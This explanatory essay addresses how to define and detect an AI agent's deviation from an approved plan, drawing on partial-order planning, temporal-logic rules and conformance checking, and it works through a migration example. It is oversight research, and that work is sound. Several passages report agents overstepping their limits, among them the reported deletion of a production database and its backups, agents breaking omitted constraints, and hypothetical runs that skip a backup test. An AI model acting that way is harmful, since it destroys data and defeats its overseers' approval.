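# Defining what counts as deviation from an approved AI plan

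## What an approved plan is and what it leaves open

An approved plan is a description of the work an AI system is to do, along with any limits attached to it, that an approver accepted before the work began. The approver is the person or system whose consent authorises the work. The executor is the AI system that carries out the plan. The monitor is a person or program that compares the execution with the plan and can halt it. The monitor is usually told just to stop the executor if the executor deviates, and this kind of stop is called a deviation-triggered halt.

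The instruction has no clear meaning until someone defines deviation. An executor can complete every step on a list and still defeat the purpose of the work, or stray from the list without harming anyone. Approvers tend to accept plans without deciding which of these the monitor should flag.

In an essay, Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford calls the general design the open agency model. It divides planning and acting among several roles, whereas many writers on AI risk imagine a single agent that forms its plans internally and then acts on them. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many candidate plans, and separate critics help select among them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors guide its revision. The plan is kept outside all of these systems, where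 people can read it, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler adds that the model does not specify which systems fill the roles, so large and very capable models could in principle fill all of them. The essay does not explain how a monitor would recognise that an agent had deviated from the plan.

### What people approve today

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can ask for a plan before any work starts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent then reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor first. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined the implementation for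 *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) and found that the plan is ordinary prose in a text file, with no added structure, which the agent reads back when it starts work.

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks actions that escalate beyond the request, that touch infrastructure it does not recognise, or that hostile content seems to have prompted. By default it also blocks many dangerous operations, including mass deletion in cloud storage. These protections are sensible, but applying general rules about kinds of action is different from comparing the work with the specific steps a user has just accepted.

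Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows the user the plan more plainly, as a list of steps in everyday language. The user can edit any step, and nothing runs until the user presses "Accept" or types the word. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) ask what should happen if the agent starts to deviate from the agreed plan. They rely mostly on the user, who can watch a live display of the agent's actions and pause it, so a deviation is whatever the user considers one. This works tolerably when someone is watching the browser window, but less well when the agent runs overnight with no one watching.

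Such systems are already used where mistakes are expensive. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a system in use at a particle accelerator in Berkeley, where operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything runs. Osprey's plans are more structured than Claude Code's, with explicit dependencies between one step's output and another's input. But the system may retry or re-plan after an error, and someone then has to decide whether the old approval covers the new plan.

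The approver doesn't have to be human either. The coding tool Kiro now offers a language model that approves routine actions for the user, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users approved 97.1% of Kiro's permission requests during one sample week, which could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them.

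### Why plans have gaps

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent with limited time to think needs plans that are fairly stable but partial. Plans need to be fairly stable because an agent that reconsiders everything at every moment gains little from having planned. They should be partial because the agent's knowledge is limited and the world changes in ways it cannot anticipate, so most of the detail in a plan for the far future is wasted effort. In their example, a person decides to pick up a book at a bookstore and leaves for later which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Because she has not committed to paying cash, she can also plan to spend all her cash at lunch without giving up her plan to buy the book.

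An AI agent also takes more actions than anyone would write into its plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a request to "investigate the failed deployment", which may lead to file reads, new processes, network connections, the use of credentials and configuration changes on the machine.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the information in it, together with the available context, does not determine one intended sequence of actions. By that standard, almost every plan written in ordinary language is underspecified. Because the definition includes context, a sentence that is specific enough at one company may not be at another.

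A capable executor sometimes fills the gaps in a plan sensibly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on requirements that their prompts omitted. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format, where convention is strong, and much worse on requirements that apply only under certain conditions. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones might do better.

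In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents rarely kept to constraints that were left out of their instructions. The study prepared 48 practical computer tasks, each in a full version and in versions that blurred or omitted the goal, the context or the constraints. It ran five models in four harnesses (a harness is the program that assembles a model's context and runs its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. With full information, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints omitted, they completed the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

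The 4.7% figure shows that an approver who checks only whether the job got done would notice nothing wrong. It is not evidence that the agents disobeyed, because Huang and colleagues placed restricted tools within the agents' reach and scored the runs against rules the agents had never received. The agents' own questions would not have helped much, because agents seldom ask when a constraint is missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents did ask would have raised the figure from 4.7% to 9.4%. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

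Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found much the same in the operation of live software, in tasks such as deleting old branches and rolling back releases. They wrote 2,208 instructions of varying vagueness and let coding agents act without confirmation. Depending on the agent, in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted, it acted on the wrong object, went further than the task required, or both. They also cite the PocketOS case of 2026, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups after an instruction that had not confined it to the test environment. *LHAW* (2026) also records a less obvious failure, in which agents that lacked information about the expected output produced work that was correct on some reading of the task but not what the user needed.

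Plans leave some things unstated partly for the reasons Bratman and colleagues gave, and partly because longer instructions cause problems of their own. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models' performance on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. The approver also has to understand the plan for the approval to mean much. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would allow far more flexible plans, but chose plain sentences because users find programs harder to understand.

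### Departure and deviation

A departure is any difference between what the executor did and what the plan's text contains. A deviation is a departure that meets the plan's definition of deviation and so triggers a consequence, such as a halt or a question to the approver.

The trace, or action log, is the time-ordered record of the executor's actions. It may run to thousands of commands where the plan has only a few lines, so departures from the plan are very common. A monitor that halted at every departure would stop almost any run within seconds, while one that halted only when an action flatly contradicted the plan's text would let nearly everything through. Unless "deviation" is defined, two competent monitors told to "halt on deviation" could read the same trace and one could halt the run while the other let it continue, without either disobeying the instruction.

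Researchers who measure how well agents follow plans must first define what counts as following one. In one experiment in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a plan and passed it to a general-purpose executor that was not required to follow it. The checker counted the plan as kept if every step it could score appeared in the trace in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. By that measure, between 12% and 68% of runs kept the plan, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Longer plans were kept less often. For one model on web tasks, the share fell from 59% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of more than ten. The three models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better. Forbidding extra actions could only have lowered these percentages, and ignoring the order of steps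 could only have raised them.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures to 21,120 runs of a programming agent. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but the agent was free to ignore it. The first measure is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, the second concerns their order, and the third penalises phases from outside the plan. In one example, the agent went straight from finding the code to patching it and then submitted the result. This run scores 0.5 on the first measure because it skipped two of the four phases, but the formula for the third gives it a perfect 1 because it added no phases from outside the plan. Whether the run counts as a deviation therefore depends on which score the monitor uses.

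A program can also enforce a definition during the work. In *Soteria* (2026), the plan lists the tools available at each point. When the model tried to skip a required check before a cancellation, a guard blocked the call and returned the list of available actions, and the model corrected itself. Deviation there means calling a tool that is not on the current list, and this definition is exact because somebody drew up the lists.

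A definition of deviation can bind the executor to steps, outcomes or an envelope. Binding steps fixes which actions the executor takes and, where it matters, their order. Binding outcomes fixes the system's final state, such as the contents of a database. An envelope is a set of declared limits on conditions, effects and resources within which the executor may act freely. One definition can combine all three. Conformance is agreement between an execution and the plan under a stated definition, so the same run can conform under one definition and deviate under another.

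### A migration and five runs

Suppose a company wants an AI executor to move 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight. The approver accepts a plan with eight steps:

1. Freeze writes to the old database.
2. Back up the records.
3. Test the backup.
4. Create the target tables.
5. Copy the records.
6. Compare checksums (short codes computed from the data, which match if the copy is faithful).
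7. Switch the application to the new database.
8. Clean up leftover files.

The plan also mentions "about six hours and $200". It doesn't define deviation, and the monitor has the usual instruction to halt if a deviation occurs. Here are five ways the night might go.

- Run 1: the executor creates the target tables first, then does the remaining steps in their listed order.
- Run 2: the executor skips the backup test. Every record arrives.
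- Run 3: the executor does every step, and its clean-up deletes the only backup.
- Run 4: the copy tool fails. The executor replaces it with a script of its own, and the job takes nine hours and costs $520.
- Run 5: the executor follows the plan exactly. Since the approval, though, another team has added a table to the old database.

To decide which of these the monitor should halt, and when, the author of the definition first writes the steps so that harmless variation falls inside the plan, then works out how the monitor will compare the log with them. That comparison cannot show whether the remaining steps still reach the goal, so the author adds a separate check for the goal and decides whether the result or the procedure governs when the two conflict. Next, the author sets limits on conditions, effects and resources, and searches the wording for phrases that an executor and a monitor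 could read differently. The author then decides how much a given departure matters and who may permit one, questions for which contract law, drug regulation and air traffic control already have detailed rules. Tolerances come after that, and they are needed because false halts also do harm. Finally, the author writes out the whole definition for one actual plan and tests it.

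## Writing steps so that harmless variation is allowed

The migration plan numbers its steps from one to eight. If that order is binding, run 1 is a deviation, because the executor created the target tables before it froze writes to the old database. But the author put the freeze first only because a list needs some order. The new tables are empty and in a different database, so the freeze, the backup and the test don't depend on when the executor creates them.

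One remedy from research on automated planning is least commitment, which means postponing each choice until something forces it. A plan's author who follows this approach specifies which of two steps comes first only where something depends on their order.

### Partial-order plans

A partial-order plan is a set of steps together with orderings between some of them, such as "freeze before backup". A linearization is a full sequence that contains every step once and respects those orderings. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, describe such a plan as a family of sequential plans that share the same actions and differ only in their order. The migration needs these orderings:

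- The freeze comes before the backup, the backup before its test, and the test before the switch.
- The freeze and the table creation both come before the copying.
- The copying comes before the comparison, the comparison before the switch, and the switch before the clean-up.

Eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, and this plan permits 16 of them, including the order in Run 1. The switch and the clean-up always come last, in that order. The other six steps form two chains of three, one running from freeze to backup test and the other from table creation to comparison. Two chains of three can interleave in 20 ways, but four of those put the copying before the freeze, which the plan doesn't allow, so 16 remain.

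The plan's author decides which orderings to keep by asking what each step needs and which earlier step supplies it. A causal link records the step that produces a condition, the condition itself, and the step that needs it. For example, copying needs the target tables to exist, and the table creation step produces that condition, so creation has to come first. There is no link between the backup and the copying because both only read from the frozen database. An approver might still want the backup finished before anything else touches the records, in which case the author can add that ordering, preferably with the reason next to it.

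A step threatens a causal link if it could fall between the link's two steps and undo the condition. The usual fix is to add an ordering constraint that puts the threatening step before the step that produces the condition or after the step that needs it. This doesn't always work in the migration. Planners represent the goal as a dummy final step that requires whatever must be true at the end. If the approver wants a backup to exist in the morning, a link runs from the backup to that final step, and a clean-up that deletes old backups threatens it. The clean-up can't move ahead of the backup or past the end of the plan. The author therefore has to change the clean-up step to something like "clean up leftover files, except the backup", and run 3 then falls outside the plan.

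This only works if the author realises that the clean-up might delete the backup. Classical planners start from a full description of what each action changes and assume that nobody else changes the world. But the step "Clean up leftover files" describes hardly any effects, and in run 5 another team changes the world too.

Loose ordering also helps once the work is under way. Muise and colleagues built a monitor that works backwards from the goal to find the situations in which some ordering of the steps can still succeed. The agent can then switch to a different order when something unexpected happens. On standard planning benchmarks, the monitor was 2 to 17 times faster than a standard monitor for a fixed sequence, and up to 2.5 times more robust. For plans with few orderings, the number of extra situations in which the agent could continue could be exponentially large. These were formal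 problems with precisely defined actions, so the results may not transfer to an agent with a command line.

### Substituted, added, repeated and omitted steps

Every linearization contains each of the eight steps exactly once, so a monitor that accepted only the 16 orders would still stop a lot of harmless work.

In run 4, the executor substituted its own script for the copy tool. Least commitment helps a little here, because planners can leave the details of a step open as well as its position. "Copy the records" leaves the choice of tool to the executor, while naming a tool makes using any other a departure. The author should name a tool only if the choice matters, for example if only that tool encrypts the records in transit.

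The executor will also add steps, such as checking disk space or reading a configuration file. Oota and colleagues' checker was lenient and ignored all extra actions. A stricter test, based on causal links, accepts an extra action if it undoes nothing that a later step needs. Restarting the old database fails this test if the restart lifts the freeze. However, the test would still allow the executor to email the customer list to a stranger, because that undoes nothing the migration needs.

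Repetition is just as common. If the network drops during copying, the executor tries again, and the log then contains two copy steps where the plan has one. Steps can also be omitted. Run 2 skipped the backup test, and that omission matters. Skipping table creation because the tables already existed from a rehearsal would do no harm, but neither run is a linearization of the plan.

Writing all of this into the plan as branches and loops would soon make it too long for an approver to read carefully.

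### Stating rules and permitting the rest

Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst argue in *DECLARE* that step-by-step languages for business processes push designers to over-specify. Suppose the only requirement is that two activities never both occur in the same case. A step-by-step model can't express that alone, so the designer has to add a decision point, choose when it comes and write conditions for each branch, although the requirement includes none of these.

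DECLARE, their prototype system, lets the designer state the rule and permits everything that no rule forbids. A DECLARE model with no rules is valid and lets people perform any activity any number of times, in any order. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) calls step-by-step models "closed", because they allow only the behavior written into them, and rule-based models "open".

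Designers pick rules from templates, such as "every A is eventually followed by B". Each template stands for a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". "A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or to the end if B never happens. The standard version of the logic applies to runs that go on forever. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for runs that end, which suits a migration better because the end of the run sets a deadline for "eventually".

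Here are three rules for the migration, where ¬ means "not" and "test" means that the backup has passed its test.

| Rule | Formula | When a monitor can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No switch before the backup passes its test | (¬switch) W test | During the run, either way |
| A comparison follows every copy | G (copy → F compare) | Only at the end |
| Nobody deletes the backup | G ¬delete-backup | A violation during the run, satisfaction only at the end |

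Run 1 follows all three rules. Run 2 breaks the rule about the backup test, and run 3 breaks the rule about deletion. A second attempt at copying is fine as long as another comparison follows, and the executor's own script in run 4 is also fine.

The author also has to decide which moment in each activity a rule refers to. In DECLARE, "A before B" normally means that A finishes before B finishes, although a designer can write rules about when activities start. This default is wrong for "freeze before copying", because a copy that started before the freeze and finished after it would pass.

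### Verdicts before the run is over

At any moment, a monitor can give a rule one of three verdicts. The rule is satisfied if nothing later could break it, violated if nothing later could repair it, and undecided otherwise. The rule about the backup test starts out undecided. It becomes satisfied if the test passes before the switch, and violated if the switch comes first. The rule about comparisons stays undecided all night because another copy or a comparison can always come later.

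De Giacomo and colleagues divide "undecided" in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped at that moment. This distinction is useful to anyone who can halt the run. Between the copying and the comparison, the executor has done nothing wrong, but a halt would leave an unchecked copy.

A program can work out these verdicts by turning each formula into a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each event in the log moves the run along an arrow. The automaton for the backup-test rule has a starting state, a state for "the test passed first" and a state for "the switch came first". No arrow leads out of the last two states, so those verdicts are final.

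Checking the rules one by one can delay the detection of a violation. Suppose the author also allows only one comparison, because comparing checksums is slow, and the executor copies, compares and copies again. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own, but the second copy requires a second comparison, which the new rule forbids, so the run can no longer satisfy both rules. Di Ciccio and Montali work through a similar conflict in university admissions, where an automaton that combines all the rules detects the violation one event before any single rule's automaton does.

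Rules can also conflict before the plan is run. Adding a rule may make some step impossible, and this is hard to notice by reading when there are many rules. DECLARE checks for such conflicts and reports a minimal set of rules that causes them. An approver should want this check, because otherwise they might approve a plan that no executor could complete without deviating.

### Warnings and forced termination in AgentLTL

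In DECLARE, the system enforces mandatory rules but only warns people who are about to break optional ones, and they can go ahead anyway. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares a similar kind of warning with a harsher response in AI agents. Its rules are temporal formulas about tool calls. A program checks each call before it runs and blocks it if it would make a rule impossible to satisfy. Rules that contain "eventually" can't be fully checked until the end of the run.

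They tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, including loops and branches, carried out with simple arithmetic tools. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the program did not intervene. In the warning setting, it blocked any call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the termination setting, the program also blocked such calls, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

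Each task's rules came from a reference run and fall into six weighted layers. The first layer requires all the tool calls in the order of the reference run and has a weight of 4. The order of particular pairs of calls and the number of calls each have a weight of 3, the choice of branch has a weight of 2, arguments taken from the prompt have 1.5, and the exact arguments of every call have 1. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules the agent followed. Each cell below gives that score and then the share of correct answers, as Elkoussy and Perez report them.

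| Model | Baseline | Warning | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
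| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but correct answers for only two. Those two gained so much that the average share of correct answers still rose slightly, from 65% to 67%. Terminating the run lowered correct answers for every model and brought the average down to 52%, presumably because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run is over. Agents repeated the blocked call after only about 2% of warnings. So a warning that the executor can override seems to be a better default than a forced stop, at least where a bad call does little damage.

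Left alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of calls, which suggests that the rules were part of the problem. Elkoussy and Perez think many of the ordering violations come from shortcuts, such as batching calls that should have been made one after another. But their tools have no side effects and always return the same output for the same input, so order can affect the answer only where one call needs another's result. In one task, a tool returns a list of numbers, a second tool handles the even ones, a third handles the odd ones and a fourth adds everything up. An agent that handled all the even numbers first would get the right total but could still fail the check.

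Some of those violations were therefore probably harmless variation. Enforcing the rules reduced the model's share of correct answers to 71.1% with warnings and 64.4% with termination, so the monitor was interrupting runs that would have ended well. Writing a fixed sequence of steps in temporal logic does not make it allow more variation.

### Choosing between a list and rules

Rules are less likely than a list to forbid harmless things, but they tend to permit whatever their author didn't think of. The three migration rules permit a run in which nothing happens at all. If the author adds "the switch must happen", the rules still permit an executor to back up the old database, test the backup and switch the application to an empty new one, because no rule requires it to copy anything. Pesic and colleagues found a similar gap in their own example, a hotel whose rules require a charge for every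 guest who checks out. A guest who leaves without checking out can avoid paying without breaking any rule. The researchers call such behaviour undesired but unavoidable.

People are also more likely to notice a list that is too strict than rules that are too loose. A strict list halts the run, so the author learns of the problem and loosens it, but loose rules can go unnoticed until the damage turns up. This favours the list for work that nobody can undo. The argument is weaker where the halt itself is harmful. Elkoussy and Perez point out that ending a multi-step transaction midway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, a halt between the freeze and the switch would leave the company unable to update its customer records.

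Large sets of rules are also hard to manage. Pesic and colleagues admit that DECLARE works poorly for large or highly structured processes, because errors get into the model, users lose track of it, and the automata grow too big to handle efficiently. They recommend combining a step-by-step model for the structured parts with rules for the loosely structured ones.

The migration plan could do the same. The eight steps and their orderings would form the skeleton, and rules would cover what else the executor does. The executor may read anything in either database. It may repeat the copying if a comparison follows, and may skip table creation if the right tables already exist. It may not write to the old database after the freeze, and it may never delete the backup. Under this version, run 1 conforms, runs 2 and 3 deviate, and run 4's steps conform, leaving aside its time and cost. Run 5 also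 conforms, because no step or rule covers a table created after the author wrote them.

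## Comparing the action log with the planned steps

An agent's log consists of commands, queries and tool calls, perhaps hundreds of them, and none is labelled with one of the eight steps that the approver read. The verdicts so far on the five runs depend on the monitor being able to tell which part of the log is the backup and which is the copying.

Conformance checking addresses this problem. It is a branch of process mining, which studies how organisations work from the records in their computer systems. The checker maps each event in the log to a step, replays the sequence on a model of the approved process and reports the differences. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) divides the main techniques into rule checks, which resemble the DECLARE rules, token replay and alignments. It also reports that few companies use conformance checking, partly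 because it can take a lot of computation and partly because a process model isn't always available. An approved plan removes the second obstacle because it supplies the model.

### Mapping commands to steps

Liu and colleagues use a program to match an agent's actions to the four phases of their bug-fixing plan. It labels reading files as finding the code and editing the application as patching. Writing and running a new test counts as reproduction if it happens before the first edit, and as validation if it happens after. Running existing tests counts as neither.

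Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, without seeing the program's labels. Agreement was 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the sample contained only actions the program had already assigned to one of the four phases, so it couldn't reveal any the program had missed.

In the migration, the verdict can depend on how logged actions are mapped to planned steps. If the mapping labels everything after the switch as "clean up", run 3 looks perfect, because the deletion of the backup is counted as part of a planned step. In run 4, the log contains a failed call to the copy tool. A mapping based on tool names counts this call as the copying and treats the script that moved the records as an extra action. The mapping should therefore use what a command did, including its arguments and any error it returned, and shouldn't rely on the executor's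 own description.

Some actions are hard to label. One action can serve two steps, although this seems to be rare. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports it for under 2% of the steps that agents took while operating a computer. A language model can label actions that fixed rules can't. In *PSPA-Bench* (2026), which used one to label the actions of smartphone agents, its labels differed from those of human annotators in 7% of cases. The checker can also keep several possible labels for an event, with a probability for each. The method in *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (2022) may then choose a less likely label because it fits the process better. This makes an ambiguous action more likely to count as following the plan, which is reasonable for a file read but probably not for a deletion.

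Agent logs usually need preparation too. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual tracing tools are meant for debugging and don't sort actions into the standard activity types that process mining software expects. The researchers converted 371 cases from four agents running a simulated coffee shop into the standard format. Ordinary conformance checking then found that the order agent had not calculated the total and the barista agent had not estimated the preparation time. The researchers had induced some of the failures, so the results don't indicate how often agents skip steps in real work.

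### Token replay

Token replay represents the plan as a Petri net, a diagram in which steps move tokens between places. For the strict eight-step list, the places form a single row with one step between each pair of neighbours. A token starts in the first place. A step can happen only if the place before it has a token, and it moves that token to the place after it.

In run 2, the freeze and the backup move the token along as planned. The next event in the log is the creation of the tables, but the token is still in front of the backup test. The replay adds a token to let the creation go ahead, and the rest of the run proceeds normally. At the end, the checker counts one added token and one left behind.

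In run 1, creation comes first, so the replay has to add a token immediately, and it later leaves one behind in front of the creation step. The count is again two for this run, even though one of the two runs is harmless and the other switched the company to a new database without a tested backup.

*Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2020) criticises the method for exaggerating the differences, because it doesn't look for the smallest set of errors that would explain the log. In Run 2, for example, a single omission counts as two errors.

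### Alignments and fitness

An alignment pairs the log with the permitted execution closest to it. A synchronous move matches an event with a planned step. A log move is an event with no matching step, and a model move is a planned step with no matching event. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) still describes alignments as the state of the art.

Here are the best alignments of runs 1 and 2 with the strict list. A dash means that there is nothing to match.

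| Run 1: log | Run 1: plan | Run 2: log | Run 2: plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| create | – | freeze | freeze |
| freeze | freeze | backup | backup |
| backup | backup | – | test |
| test | test | create | create |
| – | create | copy | copy |
| copy | copy | compare | compare |
| compare | compare | switch | switch |
| switch | switch | clean up | clean up |
| clean up | clean up | | |

A cost function gives each move a cost, and the best alignment is the one with the lowest total. As Raun and Awad (2022), in *I Will Survive*, explain, synchronous moves usually cost nothing and other moves usually cost one. Fitness then measures how well the log fits the plan:

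fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ worst-case cost)

In the worst case nothing matches, so every event is a log move and every planned step is a model move. Run 1 has eight events and the plan has eight steps, so the worst case has 16 of these moves. The best alignment has 2, because the misplaced creation is both a log move and a model move. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. Run 2 has seven events, so its worst case has 15 of these moves. Its best alignment has 1, and its fitness is 1 − 1/15 = 0.933.

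So the run that skipped the backup test gets the better score. A company that accepted any run with a fitness above 0.9 would reject run 1 and accept run 2.

The author can correct this in two ways. One is to let the checker match the log against any of the 16 permitted orders, which include the order in run 1. The other is to penalize some omissions more than others. The table shows the results with a penalty of 5 for skipping the backup test.

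| Permitted order | Cost of skipping the test | Fitness of run 1 | Fitness of run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list only | 1 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| The list only | 5 | 0.900 | 0.737 |
| Any of the 16 orders | 1 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Any of the 16 orders | 5 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

Either change reverses the ranking, and a cost of 2 would have been just enough (0.882 against 0.875). The logs are the same in every row. Whoever sets the costs has to judge whether a missing backup test matters more than an early table creation, with little guidance from the mathematics. The definition in *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) requires only that unmatched events and visible steps cost more than zero. Elkoussy and Perez likewise say their formalism doesn't determine the weights in their compliance score, although the weights strongly affect it. Costs can also depend on the size of the deviation. In *Towards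 Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020), a value slightly outside its limit costs less than one far outside it.

Fitness also depends on how finely the plan's author divides the work. Suppose the plan has eight steps and the executor runs 400 commands. The checker matches eight commands to the steps and treats the other 392 as log moves. Even if the executor did everything right, the fitness is 1 − 392/408, or about 0.04. If the author instead splits the plan into 80 small steps, one of which is the backup test, and the executor skips only that test, the fitness is 1 − 1/159, or about 0.994.

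A threshold on fitness is therefore a poor trigger for a halt. Fitness may be useful for comparing many runs of the same plan, but the monitor should act on individual moves, such as a backup test that is in the plan but missing from the log. Each action that could do serious damage should have its own label, while commands that only read data can share one.

### Precision

Fitness doesn't measure how much the plan allows. If a plan allowed everything, every run would have a fitness of 1. Process miners therefore also measure precision, which falls when the model, in this case the plan, permits a lot of behaviour that never appears in the log.

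One common method of measuring precision counts the steps the plan allows at each point in the run, then divides the number of steps taken by that total. In run 1, the plan with 16 orders allows two steps at the start (freeze or create), one after the creation, two after the freeze, two after the backup and one at each of the remaining four points. The executor took eight steps out of these 11 options, so the precision is 8/11, or 0.73. A run that follows the strict list has a precision of 1, because the list allows only one step at each point. If the plan allowed any of the eight steps at any time, the precision would be 8/64, or 0.125.

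Process miners usually calculate precision over many cases. A low figure for a single night may only mean that other nights would go differently, and it isn't the executor's fault. Precision is more useful to the plan's author, who can calculate it from rehearsals and look at the options that no run took. Some will be harmless, like the early table creation, but others may be things the author never meant to allow.

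### Checking during the run

An ordinary alignment compares the log with complete executions, so an hour into the migration it would count every remaining step as missing. A prefix alignment compares the log with the beginning of a permitted execution, so steps that may still happen aren't counted as missing.

The verdict can be ambiguous for a while. When run 2 is compared with the strict list, two explanations each involve one mismatch after the freeze, the backup and the table creation. Either the executor skipped the backup test, or it created the tables too early and the test is still to come. When the copying starts, the first explanation still involves one mismatch, but the second now involves two, because the copying would also be too early. Raun and Awad give a similar example, in which either an activity happened once too often or the one before it is missing. They leave the choice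 between alignments with equally few mismatches out of their scope.

*A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) notes that the best prefix alignment changes as the log grows. Its cost never falls, however, because removing the last events from an alignment doesn't raise its cost. A monitor can therefore detect that the executor has departed from the model before it can determine how.

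If the plan permits all 16 orders, run 2 doesn't deviate until the switch. A monitor that examines each command before it runs can still block the switch and request the test. A monitor using the strict list would have flagged run 2 earlier, at the table creation, but it would also have stopped run 1 at its first command.

Prefix alignments can't detect a step missing from the end, such as a clean-up that never happens. To detect one, the monitor needs a signal that the run is over and must then compute an ordinary alignment.

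Speed matters more during a run than afterwards. The time needed to find the best alignment can grow exponentially with the size of the log and the model. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) saves work by continuing the previous search when a new event arrives. Raun and Awad's approximate method was roughly a thousand times faster than the standard one in extreme cases, but approximate methods may miss the best alignment and so overstate the deviation. An eight-step plan is small enough that search time hardly matters.

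### Incomplete logs

If logging fails for ten minutes while the executor tests the backup, the alignment will look the same as the one for run 2. Alignments also assume that the log starts at the beginning of the process, which is wrong if someone attaches the monitor halfway through. *Conformance Checking for Trace Fragments Using Infix and Postfix Alignments* (Schuster, Föcking and colleagues, 2022) presents versions for logs that cover only the middle or the end. These stop the checker from reporting the unrecorded beginning as missing, but can't establish whether the executor did it properly. The definition should specify how the monitor handles a gap. For the backup test, the monitor could look for the test's output file or run the test again.

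A log with no gaps can still be too coarse. Vu and colleagues record each tool call as one event and treat everything inside a model call as indivisible. When the executor in run 4 starts its own copying script, a log like this has one entry for the script, whatever the script does, so the monitor would also need the database's own log. Vu and colleagues add that if the model's reasoning isn't available, an analyst can see that an agent deviated but not why.

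### Compliance and success in programming agents

Liu and colleagues' three measures are simpler than alignments because they depend only on which phases occur and when each first appears. Let Φ be the set of planned phases, T the set of phases that occur in the run, and L the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order.

- Phase compliance = |Φ ∩ T| / |Φ|
- Order compliance = L / |Φ|
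- Phase fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ T|

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. On the migration's strict list, run 1 scores 1, 0.875 and 1, which gives 0.956. Run 2 scores 0.875, 0.875 and 1, which gives 0.915, because a missing step lowers both phase compliance and order compliance. This measure therefore ranks run 1 above run 2, the reverse of the unit-cost alignment's ranking.

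The study's runs used four models and eight plan settings: the standard plan, no plan, two versions with a phase removed, two with something added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, including the two DeepSeek models, which often skipped phases when they had it.

Among runs that used the standard plan, compliance was not consistently linked to success. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs complied significantly more than failed ones. DeepSeek-V3's successful runs also complied more, but the difference could easily have been chance. GPT-5 mini's failed runs complied slightly more than its successful ones, though this too could have been chance. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction when the bug was easy and kept closer to the plan when it was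 hard, so bug difficulty probably explains why its failed runs complied more.

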